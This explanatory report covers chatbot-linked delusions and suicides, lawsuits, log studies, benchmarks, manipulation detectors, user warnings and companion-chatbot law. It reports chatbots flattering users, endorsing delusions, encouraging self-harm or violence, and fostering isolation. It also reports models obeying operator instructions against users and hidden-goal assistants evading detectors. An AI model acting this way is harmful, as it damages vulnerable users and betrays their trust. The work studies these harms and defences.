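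By December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court has yet to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and there appears to be no finding yet on what caused any of the deaths. One of the newer plaintiffs, the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, told KQED that conversations about philosophy had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

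Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions for weeks. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by his estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the suit could go ahead alongside a separate one on behalf of his mother's estate, and did not rule on what ChatGPT had done.

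Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints share long identical passages, so they are better treated as one set of allegations than as eight independent investigations.

### What clinicians have reported

Psychiatrists can examine a patient, which gives their reports an advantage over lawsuits and newspaper stories. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication, but the delusions returned three months later and she had to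 return to hospital.

The chatbot was one of several possible causes. The woman had a history of depression and anxiety, took prescription stimulants, and had slept very little before the first episode. Before the second, she had stopped the antipsychotic, gone back to the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. Stimulants and lack of sleep can each contribute to psychosis. The case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion in someone with no history of them, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could start one in a rested person who was taking no drugs.

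A larger study searched the case notes of a psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have contributed to harm. That number depends on what patients mentioned and what their doctors wrote down.

### The chat logs of 19 people

The most detailed evidence comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, or whose relatives reported it. Some answered an advertised survey, others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few. One of the 19 had died by suicide.

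The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. People sometimes mistake the first figure for the number of conversations. The longest log has 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and the shortest has 125. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be conscious". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each message fitted each code. To check its scores, the researchers coded 560 items themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The model's agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.57. The raters' agreement with one another, on a similar measure, was 0.61.

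The chatbots often flattered these users. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. On average, about 65% of a participant's chatbot messages contained praise or encouragement, and 37.5% attached great importance to the user or the user's ideas. The figure for praise is more reliable, because human raters confirmed 15 of 18 items that the program had marked as praise but only four of 13 that it had marked as exaggerating the user's importance. The researchers also counted summarising what the user had just written as sycophancy, although counsellors routinely do this.

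Every participant treated the chatbot as a person, and in all but one log it claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same point. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more inclined to romance.

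Two of the researchers checked by hand every user message that the program had marked as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. The table shows how often the chatbot reacted in each way within the next three messages. The chatbot could react to the same message in more than one way.

| Chatbot's reaction | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
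| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the user from acting | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped the user | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he thought the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her if he still wanted to.

The bottom row is the most alarming and the least certain. The paper's main text gives 17% instead of 33.3% for encouraging violence, possibly because someone copied the figure from the row above. The researchers checked all of the users' messages by hand, but not all of the chatbot's replies. In their test sample, only three of the ten replies that the program marked as encouraging violence did so, and the result for self-harm was the same. The true shares could therefore be much lower. The percentages also reflect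 very few people, since only three participants wrote more than four of the suicidal messages and only two wrote more than four of the violent ones.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so their study can't show how common delusions are. They also didn't compare these logs with logs from people who came to no harm, and chatbots may flatter those people just as much.

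### How agreement can feed a delusion

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) compare these cases to *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Their paper, *Technological folie à deux*, traces AI-induced psychosis to a feedback loop in which a vulnerable user and an agreeable model keep endorsing each other's ideas. As the user grows more confident, the model's replies change too, because the model bases them on the conversation so far. An isolated user has few other people to point out that the idea makes no sense, and one with a mental illness may find it harder to test the idea against reality.

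The loop does not require the user to be irrational, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who always changes their beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, following Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the belief is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the belief is false})}$$

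Suppose a user whose friend has not answered a message thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the friend is deliberately avoiding them. The chatbot then brings up five true facts from earlier conversations, such as a cancelled lunch, each twice as likely if the friend is avoiding the user as if not. If the facts are independent, the odds double five times, to 32 to 9, and the user is now 78% sure. The arithmetic is correct, but the user has assumed that the chatbot chose the facts fairly. A fair selection would also have included the birthday card and the long phone call last week.

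Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between ideal Bayesian users and a chatbot that tended to select whatever supported the user's latest opinion. Some users became almost certain of something false. Preventing the chatbot from making false statements did not solve the problem, because a misleading selection of true statements can have the same effect. Warning users about sycophancy didn't fully solve it either, because a warned user still can't tell whether the chatbot mentioned a particular fact because it was important or because it supported the user's opinion.

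This result comes from a simplified model of a person. It shows that sycophancy could be enough to produce a spiral, but not how often it does. Unlike the modeled person, real users can ask a friend or get bored and stop chatting.

### Simulated patients

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each case and what had followed, then wrote new scenarios with the same pattern for users of different ages, sexes and incomes. In one case, a man became attached to a chatbot and later turned on his family and the police. In a scenario based on it, a teenager argued with their carers about screen time while a chatbot called the limits unjust.

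For each of 2,160 scenarios, the researchers generated a series of user messages in which the condition got worse in stages, based on clinical descriptions of how such illnesses develop. They ran every scenario on GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of the replies as making things worse, 53% as making them better and 10% as neutral. In some high-risk scenarios, certain models made things worse more than 70% of the time.

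These percentages measure how models answered a very difficult set of messages, not how often chatbots harm people. The researchers planned for the simulated users to get worse, so even a perfect reply could not have helped them. The judge saw each reply without the earlier conversation. This kept its ratings independent, but it could have missed harm that built up gradually or misread a reply that made sense in context. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and was one of the models tested, and a smaller version of it was the judge, so any blind spots the two models share could have affected the whole study.

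### A million and a half real conversations

Anthropic can study far more ordinary chatbot conversations than outside researchers usually can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to examine about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Among other things, they looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. They found severe potential in about one conversation in 1,300, for example where Claude had emphatically endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. Milder forms were considerably more common. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others.

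One in 1,300 is about 1,150 conversations in the sample, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have many more. But the figure is hard to interpret because classifiers make mistakes, which matter most when the behavior being measured is rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750 false alarms in a sample of this size. It would also miss a plausible-sounding delusion that the user stated calmly.

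The classifiers measured *potential* because they had no information about what happened to users afterwards. One user who seemed convinced of an idea may have dropped it by the next day, while another may have stopped taking their medication. The figure also counts conversations rather than people, so the 1,150 conversations could have come from 1,150 users with one such conversation each, or from far fewer users who were in serious trouble for weeks.

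### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

Suicide is common enough that many chatbot users would die by it even if chatbots had no effect. The worldwide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users in September 2025. If those users were typical of the world's population, the expected number of suicides among them each year would be

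$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 72{,}000$$

Some people who die by suicide will have talked to ChatGPT in their last weeks, and some will have told it how they felt. A list of such deaths, however long, can't show that chatbots increase the risk. Researchers would need to compare the suicide rate among heavy users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots, and nobody seems to have done this.

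The known cases are also highly selected. They became public because a family sued, a journalist investigated or someone joined a support group, and each of these is more likely when a chatbot wrote something shocking. Cases where a chatbot helped get much less attention. In a survey by Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These answers are self-reported too, and come from people who had chosen to keep using the app, but they mean chatbots could be either increasing or decreasing suicide overall.

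Many of those harmed were already ill, as were most of the people in the cases that RAND counted. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Bipolar disorder can cause delusions and suicidal thoughts on its own. But an existing illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, since someone with a manageable condition may become dangerously unwell if a confidant keeps agreeing with their worst ideas. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

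The evidence that chatbots sometimes worsen existing delusions is fairly strong. In the logs, chatbots endorse delusions in detail over thousands of messages, the clinical case shows the same pattern, and there is a plausible mechanism. It is much less certain that chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or that they have raised the number of suicides. The month-long trials of ordinary use found little effect on average mental health, but they were too small to detect effects this rare.

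### What an adversary could learn from these cases

The chatbots in these cases were mostly affectionate and agreeable. An adversary who wanted to do serious harm might therefore do more with a chatbot that supported a user's worst beliefs than with a rude or gloomy one. The agreeable chatbot would also be less likely to drive people away. The users in the log study stayed for months, and Claude's users rated the worrying conversations more highly.

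However, agreement gives an adversary little control over the outcome. A sycophantic chatbot strengthens whatever the user already believes, which could be a harmless theory about physics. To push someone toward a particular belief, the chatbot would have to steer the user instead of agreeing, and in the experiments on hidden goals, steering moved beliefs by only about ten points out of 100 on average. Most users would probably not develop delusions, so an adversary would have the most success with people who were already unwell.

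The rates at which ordinary chatbots do harm are also a poor guide to the harm a hostile one could do. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to discourage suicide and have kept adding safeguards, but an adversary could remove such protections from an open-weight model. If a user did come to harm, the logs might look just like those of the 19 people and contain no sign that anyone had intended it.

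## Do chatbot models refuse to harm their users, and can manipulation be detected?

Some models refuse to act against their users even when an operator tells them to, but ten of 15 leading models complied in a late 2025 test. Refusal also doesn't protect users from an adversary who can retrain the model. Programs that search conversations for manipulation miss most of it or raise many false alarms. But people resist manipulation better when they get specific, accurate warnings.

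### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. In OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the hard rules at the top as "not overridable by users or developers" ("developers" includes operators). Users or operators can change the defaults below them. The policy against abusing the user has a fairly low level of authority, so the chatbot should generally comply if a user asks to be roasted.

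This exception is reasonable because the user asked for the insults and nothing is hidden. The roasting example doesn't show whether it would also be reasonable for an operator to have the chatbot insult people who didn't ask for it.

Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, covers how Claude should weigh the wishes of Anthropic, operators and users, and takes precedence over the company's more detailed guidelines. The January 2026 version lets operators restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against them. An instruction to make lonely users feel worse would plainly break that rule.

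Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that good model behaviour can't prevent every risk and calls itself "just one component of our overall safety strategy".

### Telling models to disregard wellbeing

In November 2025, a public benefit corporation called Building Humane Technology released HumaneBench, which tests whether models look after the people they talk to. According to *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025), it has 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight, or someone in a toxic relationship asking whether they are overreacting. The test measures replies against eight principles, including honesty, healthy relationships and respect for the user's attention.

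The researchers tested each model with no special instructions, with instructions to prioritise human wellbeing, and with instructions to disregard it. They put these instructions in the system prompt, as an operator would, so the last condition is a simple imitation of an operator deliberately steering a model against its users.

With no special instructions, all 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that 10 of them switched from helpful to harmful behaviour when told to disregard wellbeing. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably.

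*Can AI Be Humane?*, Building Humane Technology's earlier announcement of the results, gives a failure rate of 71% for 14 models, with three holding up. Ten failures would be 71% of 14 models and 67% of 15, so the company most likely added one model, which held up, and the number of failures stayed at ten.

Google's Gemini 3 was among the failures. The researchers gave it the hostile instructions and asked how it would answer a user who wondered whether it had feelings. It suggested a reply that described the user as different from everyone else and included the question "do you feel that spark when we talk, too?" This is emotional manipulation, but it encourages attachment rather than distress. HumaneBench covers many kinds of bad behaviour, so its failure rate doesn't show how many models would try to make someone anxious or sad.

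This test's scores are from 2025 and are not a guide to current products, because newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, four models kept to their principles under instructions that led most of the others to abandon theirs, which suggests that developers can train models to resist a hostile operator.

### Newer models under pressure

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Their benchmark combines 809 measures from 26 sources, including HumaneBench. For each measure, a language model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model then played the user for up to six turns and pressured the chatbot to fail, and a third judged the conversation. This produced 48,540 conversations, six per measure for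 each chatbot.

In ImpactBench, the models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the conversations that tested for harm. On the measures from HumaneBench, the figures were 64.4% and 34.0%. These can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, because ImpactBench uses pass-or-fail scoring and its simulated users were persistent.

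Some of the worst results concerned emotional dependence. Each measure covers 60 conversations, and the pass rates imply that the models invited the user to keep talking in 59 of them, used pet names or endearments in 52, and encouraged social isolation in 46.

In one conversation, a simulated user complained that their sister had given unwanted advice when they told her about stress at work. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". That reply would suit an adversary who wanted to separate the user from their sister, but it came from an ordinary model being sycophantic.

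Unlike HumaneBench, ImpactBench doesn't give models hostile instructions, so it is mainly evidence about unintended harm. The researchers describe it as a stress test and warn that its failure rates don't show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use. They tested the models without the safeguards, memory and instructions that a finished product might have, and some models may have recognised that they were being tested.

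People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Several outside experts rated the same conversations on four of the HumaneBench measures. Any two experts gave the same rating only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the measure, though the automated judge matched their majority rating 83% of the time.

### An adversary with their own copy

The six closed models in ImpactBench avoided harmful behaviour 62% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the four that anyone can download. Some of the downloadable models are fairly small, which may explain part of the gap. But even with perfect scores, the downloadable models would not be safe if an adversary used them.

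A model refuses because its developer trained it to. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that produce everything it writes, including its refusals. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's computers, and operators can only send messages and receive replies. The developer can therefore correct the model or cut off a customer who misuses it. If the model is downloadable, an adversary can train it further toward a different goal. The developer can't see this happening or recall the copy, and releasing a safer version doesn't change the copy already downloaded.

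Refusals can weaken even when nobody is trying to remove them, as happened when Williams and colleagues trained a model to win users' approval.

An adversary who can choose the model can also avoid the strictest ones, so users' overall safety depends more on the least strict capable model than on the strictest. Refusal is more useful against people who can't choose the model, such as someone who publishes a hostile companion on another company's app, or an employee who can change the system prompt but not the model. It may also stop a fraudster who lacks the skill to retrain a model.

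### Looking for manipulation in the text

If a model doesn't refuse to manipulate a user, another program might still detect the manipulation. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to play both assistants and users. The simulated users faced eight kinds of decision, such as what to have for lunch, whether to confront a close friend and whether to report wrongdoing at work. About a fifth of the assistants had secret instructions to lead the user to a choice that went against the user's goals.

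The malicious assistants used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. In one conversation, an assistant praised the user's father, described how reporting wrongdoing could ruin the user's career, and then offered a more cautious plan as the safe choice. Simulated users often rejected open contradiction. But they accepted the assistant's advice 36% of the time when it could plan ahead and answer their first reaction, compared with 2% when it had no plan and only one attempt.

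To catch these assistants, Pi and colleagues used a method called intent-aware prompting. A language model first summarises what each speaker seems to want. It then reads the summaries together with the conversation and decides whether there is manipulation. The researchers tried this with a yes-or-no answer and with a score from 0 to 10, where a cut-off of 2 worked best. Their detailed results give these overall error rates:

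| Detector's answer | Malicious assistants missed | Honest assistants accused |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 73% | 0.2% |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 20% | 2.0% |

The yes-or-no version did best on financial decisions, where it missed 48% of malicious assistants. It missed 81% on social relationships, which included the question about confronting a friend. Pi and colleagues suggest that bad financial advice contains clearer signs, such as misleading claims about investments. Assistants that planned ahead were more persuasive but got lower manipulation scores, which made them harder to catch.

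The scoring version looks good enough to use, but malicious assistants are probably much rarer in real life than in this experiment. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves one. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 would be malicious, and the detector would catch 80 of them. It would also flag 2% of the 99,900 honest ones, or about 2,000. The share of its alarms that were correct would be

$$\frac{0.80 \times 100}{0.80 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 99{,}900} \approx 0.04$$

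so about 24 out of 25 alarms would be false.

The same detector would be more useful for checking an entire app. If an auditor held 100 test conversations with an app, the detector would flag about 80 of them if the app was hostile and about two if it was honest. This would work only if the app treated the auditor like everyone else, so an adversary who targeted only one person would pass the audit.

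These error rates are also optimistic. Pi and colleagues appear to have chosen the cut-off using the same conversations they reported on, and the assistants made at most two recommendations to simulated users. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at both manipulating users and detecting manipulation.

### Warning the user

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether warnings help real people. They randomly assigned 488 American adults to talk to a chatbot with or without an interface called DISARM. In both groups, the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. The researchers adapted the chatbot from the experiment by Shen and colleagues and used the eight topics on which beliefs had changed most in that experiment.

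After the chatbot's third reply, people in the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic, describing the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary kept a running count of the tactics used in the conversation.

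People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction and a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.50). The warnings also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. They had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow the advice.

Few people confronted the chatbot. In the DISARM group, about 40% of messages showed no resistance, 28% disputed what the chatbot wrote, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more. This is a correlation, though, and people who already found the advice convincing had less reason to resist.

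This result is much better than that of Greubel and colleagues, who found that disclosing a bank's interest in its chatbot's advice did not protect people. DISARM's warnings were far more specific, identifying the phrase and the aim while the user was reading the reply.

However, DISARM relied on the chatbot to reveal its tactics. The chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface showed people that choice. A real adversary would not disclose this information. Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics using a language model that read only the text, but gave up. On 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa between 0.35 and 0.49), and the model agreed with them hardly better than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment therefore shows what accurate warnings could achieve if someone found a way to produce them.

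The study also doesn't show how much the details of the warnings mattered. No group got only the opening notice, and none got false warnings about an honest chatbot, so some of the benefit may have come from general suspicion. If so, a detector with many false alarms would teach people either to distrust good advice or to ignore the tags. The researchers also worry that DISARM could become a "protective honeypot" by making people feel safe enough to keep talking to a chatbot they should leave. They measured beliefs and trust but not mood, so it is unknown whether a warning makes a cruel remark hurt less.

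### Harm that builds up over weeks

A program that judges one message at a time will often miss the multi-turn harm that Ifländer and colleagues describe. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* gives the example of a model that began by asking a student for ideas and ended by supplying the whole essay.

Counting can make this kind of pattern visible. Suppose an ordinary chatbot raises a doubt about the user's friends in 2% of its replies and a hostile one does so in 6%. One such reply is only three times as likely to come from the hostile chatbot, which is weak evidence if hostile chatbots are rare. But suppose a monitor finds 12 of them among 200 replies. If each reply is independent of the others, that result is

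$$3^{12} \times \left(\frac{0.94}{0.98}\right)^{188} \approx 210$$

times as likely with the hostile chatbot. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An ordinary chatbot might also reach 12 with a user who is going through a bad quarrel and keeps bringing it up.

Existing tests can't settle this, since even ImpactBench's conversations end after six turns. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that this is too short to capture slow changes such as growing dependence.

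A monitor that counts over weeks also has to keep weeks of private conversation, or at least a running record of what it found. With a companion chatbot, this could include details of a user's marriage, health, sexual interests and suicidal thoughts. Many companion apps already collect such conversations, as Brigham and colleagues found, so the extra loss of privacy depends mostly on who else gets to read them. If a person had to check every alarm in the example of 100,000 conversations, they would read about 2,000 innocent ones to find 80 malicious ones. A thief or dishonest employee who got hold of the stored record could also use it as a detailed guide to each user's weak points.

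Monitoring on the user's own phone would keep the record away from companies, but not from an abusive partner who knows the passcode. Auditors who pose as users avoid this privacy problem because nobody has to read a real person's messages, but they can't easily reproduce a friendship of several months.

### Which harms each defence could stop

| Defence | Deliberate hostile steering | Commercial design | Unintended harm |
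|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Weak if the adversary picks or retrains the model | Partial, since the operator may never give an openly harmful instruction | Good, since everyone involved wants it to work |
| Automatic detection | Possible for outside auditors, but poor at finding a single victim | Useful for comparing apps | Poor if the detector looks for bad intentions |
| Warnings to the user | Promising, but someone other than the adversary must provide them | Promising for the same reason, though operators have little incentive | Untested |
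| Monitoring whole conversations | Useless if only the adversary holds the record | Possible, but the operator may profit from what it finds | Good, at a cost to privacy |

These ratings are judgements from limited evidence, and no study has compared the four defences directly. Most of the defences depend on the operator's cooperation, which an adversary would not give. A hostile app would not display DISARM's tags, so the warnings would have to come from the phone, the browser or another independent program.

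Developers have made the most visible progress on unintended harm. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that models have improved at recognising users in danger, and Anthropic told the outlet that it uses classifiers designed to recognise signs of crisis. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that chatbots struggled when the risk was subtle in tests by the company Mpathic, in which trained psychologists held longer conversations with them. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice on this kind of problem. A user whom a chatbot has slowly turned against a friend might show no sign of crisis at all, so a safeguard that depends on such signs would not be triggered.

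## What does the law forbid?

China's rules fairly clearly forbid the operator of a companion chatbot from secretly instructing it to make lonely users anxious whenever they try to leave. The European Union's ban applies only if significant harm is likely, and California's chatbot law doesn't forbid the practice when the user is an adult.

Lawmakers have mostly given chatbot companies three duties: to tell users they are talking to a machine, to respond when a user is in crisis, and to avoid manipulative design. Only a ban on manipulative design would directly stop this operator, because a chatbot can say it is a machine and offer a helpline number while still following the secret instruction. Most of the rules address commercial design and unintended harm, so a deliberately hostile operator is an unusual case for them.

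### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few practices outright. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Two of them, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern manipulation. Under point (a), an authority would have to establish three things about the anxious companion:

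- *Technique.* The system must use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A secret instruction to frighten people probably qualifies as purposefully manipulative.
- *Distortion of behaviour.* The technique must have the aim or effect of changing what people do by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Here the decision is to stay, and the operator could argue that someone who lingers out of worry still understands the choice.
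- *Significant harm.* The changed behaviour must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. One uneasy evening would almost certainly not count, but months of isolation or lost sleep might.

Harm would be the hardest of these to prove. In the experiments on manipulative goodbyes, even the most effective reply kept people chatting less than 90 seconds longer than an ordinary one did. An authority would need evidence about particular users, or about how months of such replies affect people.

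Point (b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the two bans as complementary, with one aimed at preventing covert influence and the other at protecting vulnerable people. Under point (b), the authority would not have to show that the technique was manipulative. But the list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness. Some lonely users would qualify because they are old or have a disability. For the rest, the authority would have to argue that loneliness is a "specific social situation", although the Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

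Both bans also apply only when behaviour changes, so an adversary who makes users miserable without affecting what they do may fall outside Article 5.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Krook argues that the EU's AI Act is unlikely to prevent harm from long conversations. He applies Article 5(1)(a) to the Belgian man who died after confiding in the chatbot Eliza for six weeks. A court would need proof that the chatbot had purposefully manipulated him, and that the conversations, rather than his existing despair, had caused his death. The company wanted his attention, and his death did not serve that aim.

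The Act's recitals, the explanatory text at the beginning, answer part of this objection. They include harm that accumulates over time and do not require the company to have intended it. Krook acknowledges both points, and adds that publicity about earlier cases has arguably made such harm foreseeable. Causation is still a problem. Krook compares the Belgian case to that of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended more than 20,000 images and videos about depression and self-harm. A coroner concluded that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. Krook treats this as a precedent for harm by accumulation, but it is a weak one because a British inquest does not decide legal liability or bind EU courts.

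Krook's objection is strongest for unintended harm, where nobody told the chatbot to upset anyone. In the example, the operator wrote an instruction, so an authority that obtained it could easily prove purpose.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the banned practices in February 2025 and another version that July (European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025)). The guidelines, which run to well over 100 pages, advise the authorities that enforce the Act and the companies that must comply with it. They are not binding, as DLA Piper (2025) noted of the draft, so courts will have to decide how much slow harm is enough for a ban to apply.

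### China's rules on companions

Five Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate human personality and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that do not involve such interaction.

The rule that best fits the example is Article 19, which requires providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword. Providers may not obstruct the user by carrying on the conversation. This is based on the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). An inspector would not have to prove harm or even distress. It might be enough to type a goodbye and record the reply, as De Freitas and his co-authors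 did with six apps, if the authorities treat a goodbye as a request to leave.

Article 8 contains broader bans, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out in English. Providers may not cater excessively to users in ways that make them dependent and damage their real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Neither ban fits the example perfectly, because frightening people is not catering to them, and staying online a little longer may not be an unreasonable decision. Article 10 may be more useful, because it forbids providers from making psychological control or addiction a goal of the service. The secret instruction would be good evidence of such a goal.

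Unlike the European bans, Article 8 also forbids content that damages users' dignity and mental health, such as verbal abuse, even if it doesn't change what the user does. Quietly raising doubts about a user's friends would be harder to classify as abuse.

The Measures also require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a pop-up to anyone who seems dependent. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must offer calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If a user's life is in danger or they face a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to collect those contacts, which would give a hostile operator the name of someone close to each user.

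Minors and elderly people get extra protection. For example, providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like companions. A lonely 40-year-old is protected only by the general rules. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that identifying vulnerable people by age is too narrow and proposes considering mental condition as well.

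### How Chinese companies responded

Several companies withdrew features instead of adapting them. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that on 3 July TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told users of its chatbot Doubao that their customised characters would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". The next day, Alibaba announced that its chatbot Qwen's human-like and user-created characters would end on 10 July, after which users could no longer open their past conversations. Tencent also suspended the characters on its chatbot Yuanbao, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026).

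ByteDance stayed in the companion business, though. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). This separation may make it easier to apply the rules to companions while keeping the main chatbot outside the rules' scope, but it isn't evidence that the companions became safer.

The withdrawals also hurt some users. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Her case can't show how common such distress was, but it resembles the reaction to Replika's update in 2023. The Measures require providers to give notice before ending a service but set no minimum period, and Qwen gave some users less than a week.

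### California and the other states

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mostly concerns disclosure and crises. Operators must have a protocol to keep companion chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They must tell a user that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. None of these rules forbids a companion chatbot from making an adult anxious about leaving. The protocol would apply if the user mentioned suicide, but the law would still allow the chatbot to frighten them again afterwards.

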